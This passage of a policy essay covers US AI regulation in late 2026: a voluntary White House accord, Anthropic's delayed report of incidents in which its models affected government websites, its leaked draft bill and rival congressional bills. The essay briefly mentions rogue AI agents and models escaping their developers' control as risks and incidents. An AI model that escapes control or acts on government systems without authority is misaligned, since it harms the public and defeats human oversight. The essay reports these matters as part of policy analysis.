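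Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. Constantin points out that the European Union is also strengthening liability, and will apply strict product liability to standalone software from December 9. Liability has an advantage when nobody trusts the companies, because a court can award damages without believing anything a company said about safety. But damages come after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

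Sacks also complained that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability. But Amodei's November proposal would let people sue a lab even if it had obeyed the law.

### The president as host

On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the industry's leaders at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

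The voluntary accord contains no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". It isn't clear how they could, because each company's auditors report to its own board and its rivals may never learn what the auditors found. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had a similar problem in its early years.

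The change of host seems to have helped persuade Meta to sign. The company had rejected the European code of practice, but Zuckerberg signed the accord and explained its audits to reporters himself. Refusing the president on camera would have been awkward, and signing didn't require Meta to endorse anything Anthropic had written.

The text had also changed. The accord has none of the limits on pace that Amodei had asked for, and nothing in it could stop a release. According to the Associated Press, companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Meta might have signed a text this mild from almost any sponsor, so the accord is weak evidence that the host made the difference.

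The White House wasn't a fully neutral host either. Zuckerberg said the industry leaders had drafted the principles. Trump planned to name someone to oversee the agreement, but only after consulting the industry. The government had endorsed a standard that the companies largely wrote and would largely enforce.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability" and regulation. His objection to self-policing would apply to any group of companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was more concerned about these companies in particular, and cited their recent hacking incidents as a reason to make sure their intentions match the public interest.

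### What Anthropic didn't mention at the meeting

On October 8, nine days after the accord, Anthropic told US officials about safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. It published a blog post about them the next evening, a Friday. Amodei had attended the White House meeting without disclosing them. "They were hiding the ball," an official said in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

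Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. Amodei had admitted to some incidents in his September essay. The government was still developing a process for reporting incidents, so Anthropic may not have had a clear deadline.

Even so, the delay hurt Anthropic's credibility on incident reporting, where its proposal most needed it. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to report incidents at every lab. An official who thinks Anthropic was slow to report its own incidents has reason to doubt the company's promises, but also a better reason to want that rule.

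Curi found that lawmakers in both parties were frustrated. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei in October to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Republican Senator John Curtis called the industry out of touch with everyday Americans. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said people can't trust billionaires to keep them safe. Lawmakers also said executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

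Moreno disliked how Amodei talks about danger, but a company will struggle to justify a safety rule without mentioning the danger it addresses. Khanna's complaint is a reason to have public rules, which Amodei was also requesting by then. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should make the AI industry's political money an issue. If Democrats follow that advice, legislators who publicly side with a lab will suffer politically, however much the lab improves its proposal.

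Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said that the company ultimately wanted to keep states from regulating.

### The leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The company confirmed that the draft was real. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June.

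The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The same two numbers appear in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a large developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead used them to define when the government could stop a model, and also required the risk to be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for planning can be too high for an emergency power, because by the time officials can show that a disaster is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it.

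The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model.

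Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and blocking it would cost a total of $100 million. The expected damage is $200 million, so blocking the model is worthwhile. But a judge who counts only the $100 million and asks whether a 2% risk is imminent could easily refuse to block it.

Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, though that deadline doesn't limit how long the assessment can take. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

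Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A review stops helping a distrusted company's proposal if the reviewer is too likely to approve anything, as in the earlier illustration, and this is more likely when labs choose and pay their own reviewers.

Washington was already suspicious of evaluators. Anthropic had suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as one possible outside evaluator. Sacks questioned METR's independence, and Olson reports that industry skeptics pointed to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Some people with Washington connections told Axios they might start their own evaluation groups.

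According to Stanciuc, the draft would preempt some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Anthropic had broadly opposed preemption, so this part surprised people in Washington.

### Measured against the FRONTIER Act

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim, who covers AI policy for the publication Transformer, thought Anthropic's bill was much weaker overall but better in places.

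| Issue | Anthropic's draft | Compared with the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Required, but with no licensing or standards | Weaker |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Only through a demanding court process | Weaker |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly preempted | Similar |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Preempted | Weaker |
| Security at AI companies | Specific protocols | Stronger |
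| Models that escape containment, and automated AI research | Covered | Stronger |

Hashim also criticized the draft as too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With many state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules, which is an odd thing for a company to propose when it expects AI to change so quickly.

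Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants to become law. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay, for instance, were too new to include.

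Cimino promised to rewrite the language on preemption, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He was less specific about the other complaints. He said the bar for blocking couldn't be "so high that the power never gets used", but he wanted to guard against abuse. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

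Cimino compared the court process to the one for urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz pointed out that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward, because some AI accidents could be irreversible.

Anthropic believed it had recently experienced the abuse that Cimino wanted to prevent. Mowshowitz agrees that the government's action against Fable 5 in June was improvised and damaging. Hashim says the draft grew out of that experience and describes Anthropic as a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". If Hashim is right, the dispute with the administration affected the content of the proposal as well as its reception.

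### Was it the text or the name?

Most of the evidence suggests that the critics were angry about the proposal's text. They named particular clauses and could explain what each would do. Many were safety advocates who had long wanted stricter regulation and might have been Anthropic's natural allies, so simple dislike of the company doesn't explain their anger. Anthropic also conceded part of their case by promising to rewrite the text.

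Preemption can provoke a backlash whoever proposes it. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a similar draft bill, without a lab's name on it, that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which advocates presented in October as the better alternative.

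Sacks's reaction also fits this explanation. On October 17 he wrote that some of the draft bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", which he would have had little reason to say if he were rejecting whatever Anthropic wrote. He objected that the bill covered too many companies, while safety advocates objected that it asked too little of the biggest ones, and both objections could be right.

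Timing probably made the reaction worse. The draft might have looked like a respectable compromise in June, but by October a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents had raised expectations of what a federal law should do.

Advocates judged Anthropic's bill against the company's description of itself, and Hashim's main complaint was that the bill made its safety-first pitch "ring hollow". An equally weak bill from a trade association would probably have disappointed nobody, because nobody would have expected better. Anthropic's name also attracted attention, as a working group chair's name did at the IETF, and Politico had a story because Anthropic wrote the draft.

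The leak damaged Anthropic's reputation more than distrust of the company damaged the bill. Curi reports that Cimino's partial retreat increased distrust in Washington, where people already found Anthropic's positions hard to follow. That response was harsh, since adopters normally want a company to change its text after criticism. But Anthropic's earlier position matters here, because the company says it has opposed preemption unless it comes with rigorous federal rules, and its critics thought the draft offered preemption without that rigor.

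### Public opinion and the bills in December

Legislators see little public goodwill toward the industry. Curi cites an ABC News and Ipsos poll in which a majority of Americans considered AI bad for society. The poll didn't directly measure trust in the companies, but Amodei himself called the public's negative view of AI "a crisis of trust" in August and said the industry couldn't fix it with "a glitzy marketing campaign".

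The more direct Verasight poll found wide suspicion of the companies' own proposals and overwhelming support for disclosure and outside review. A legislator's safest response to both findings is to propose strict rules and keep the companies' names off them.

Members of Congress had started to do roughly that by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

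Some provisions in the bills closely resemble what Amodei had asked for, including evaluators inside the labs and the power to stop a release. The sponsors may not have taken these ideas from him, since safety advocates had wanted similar rules. The bills took the opposite approach to preemption from Anthropic's October draft, and none would override stronger state laws.

None of the three bills has become law. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.
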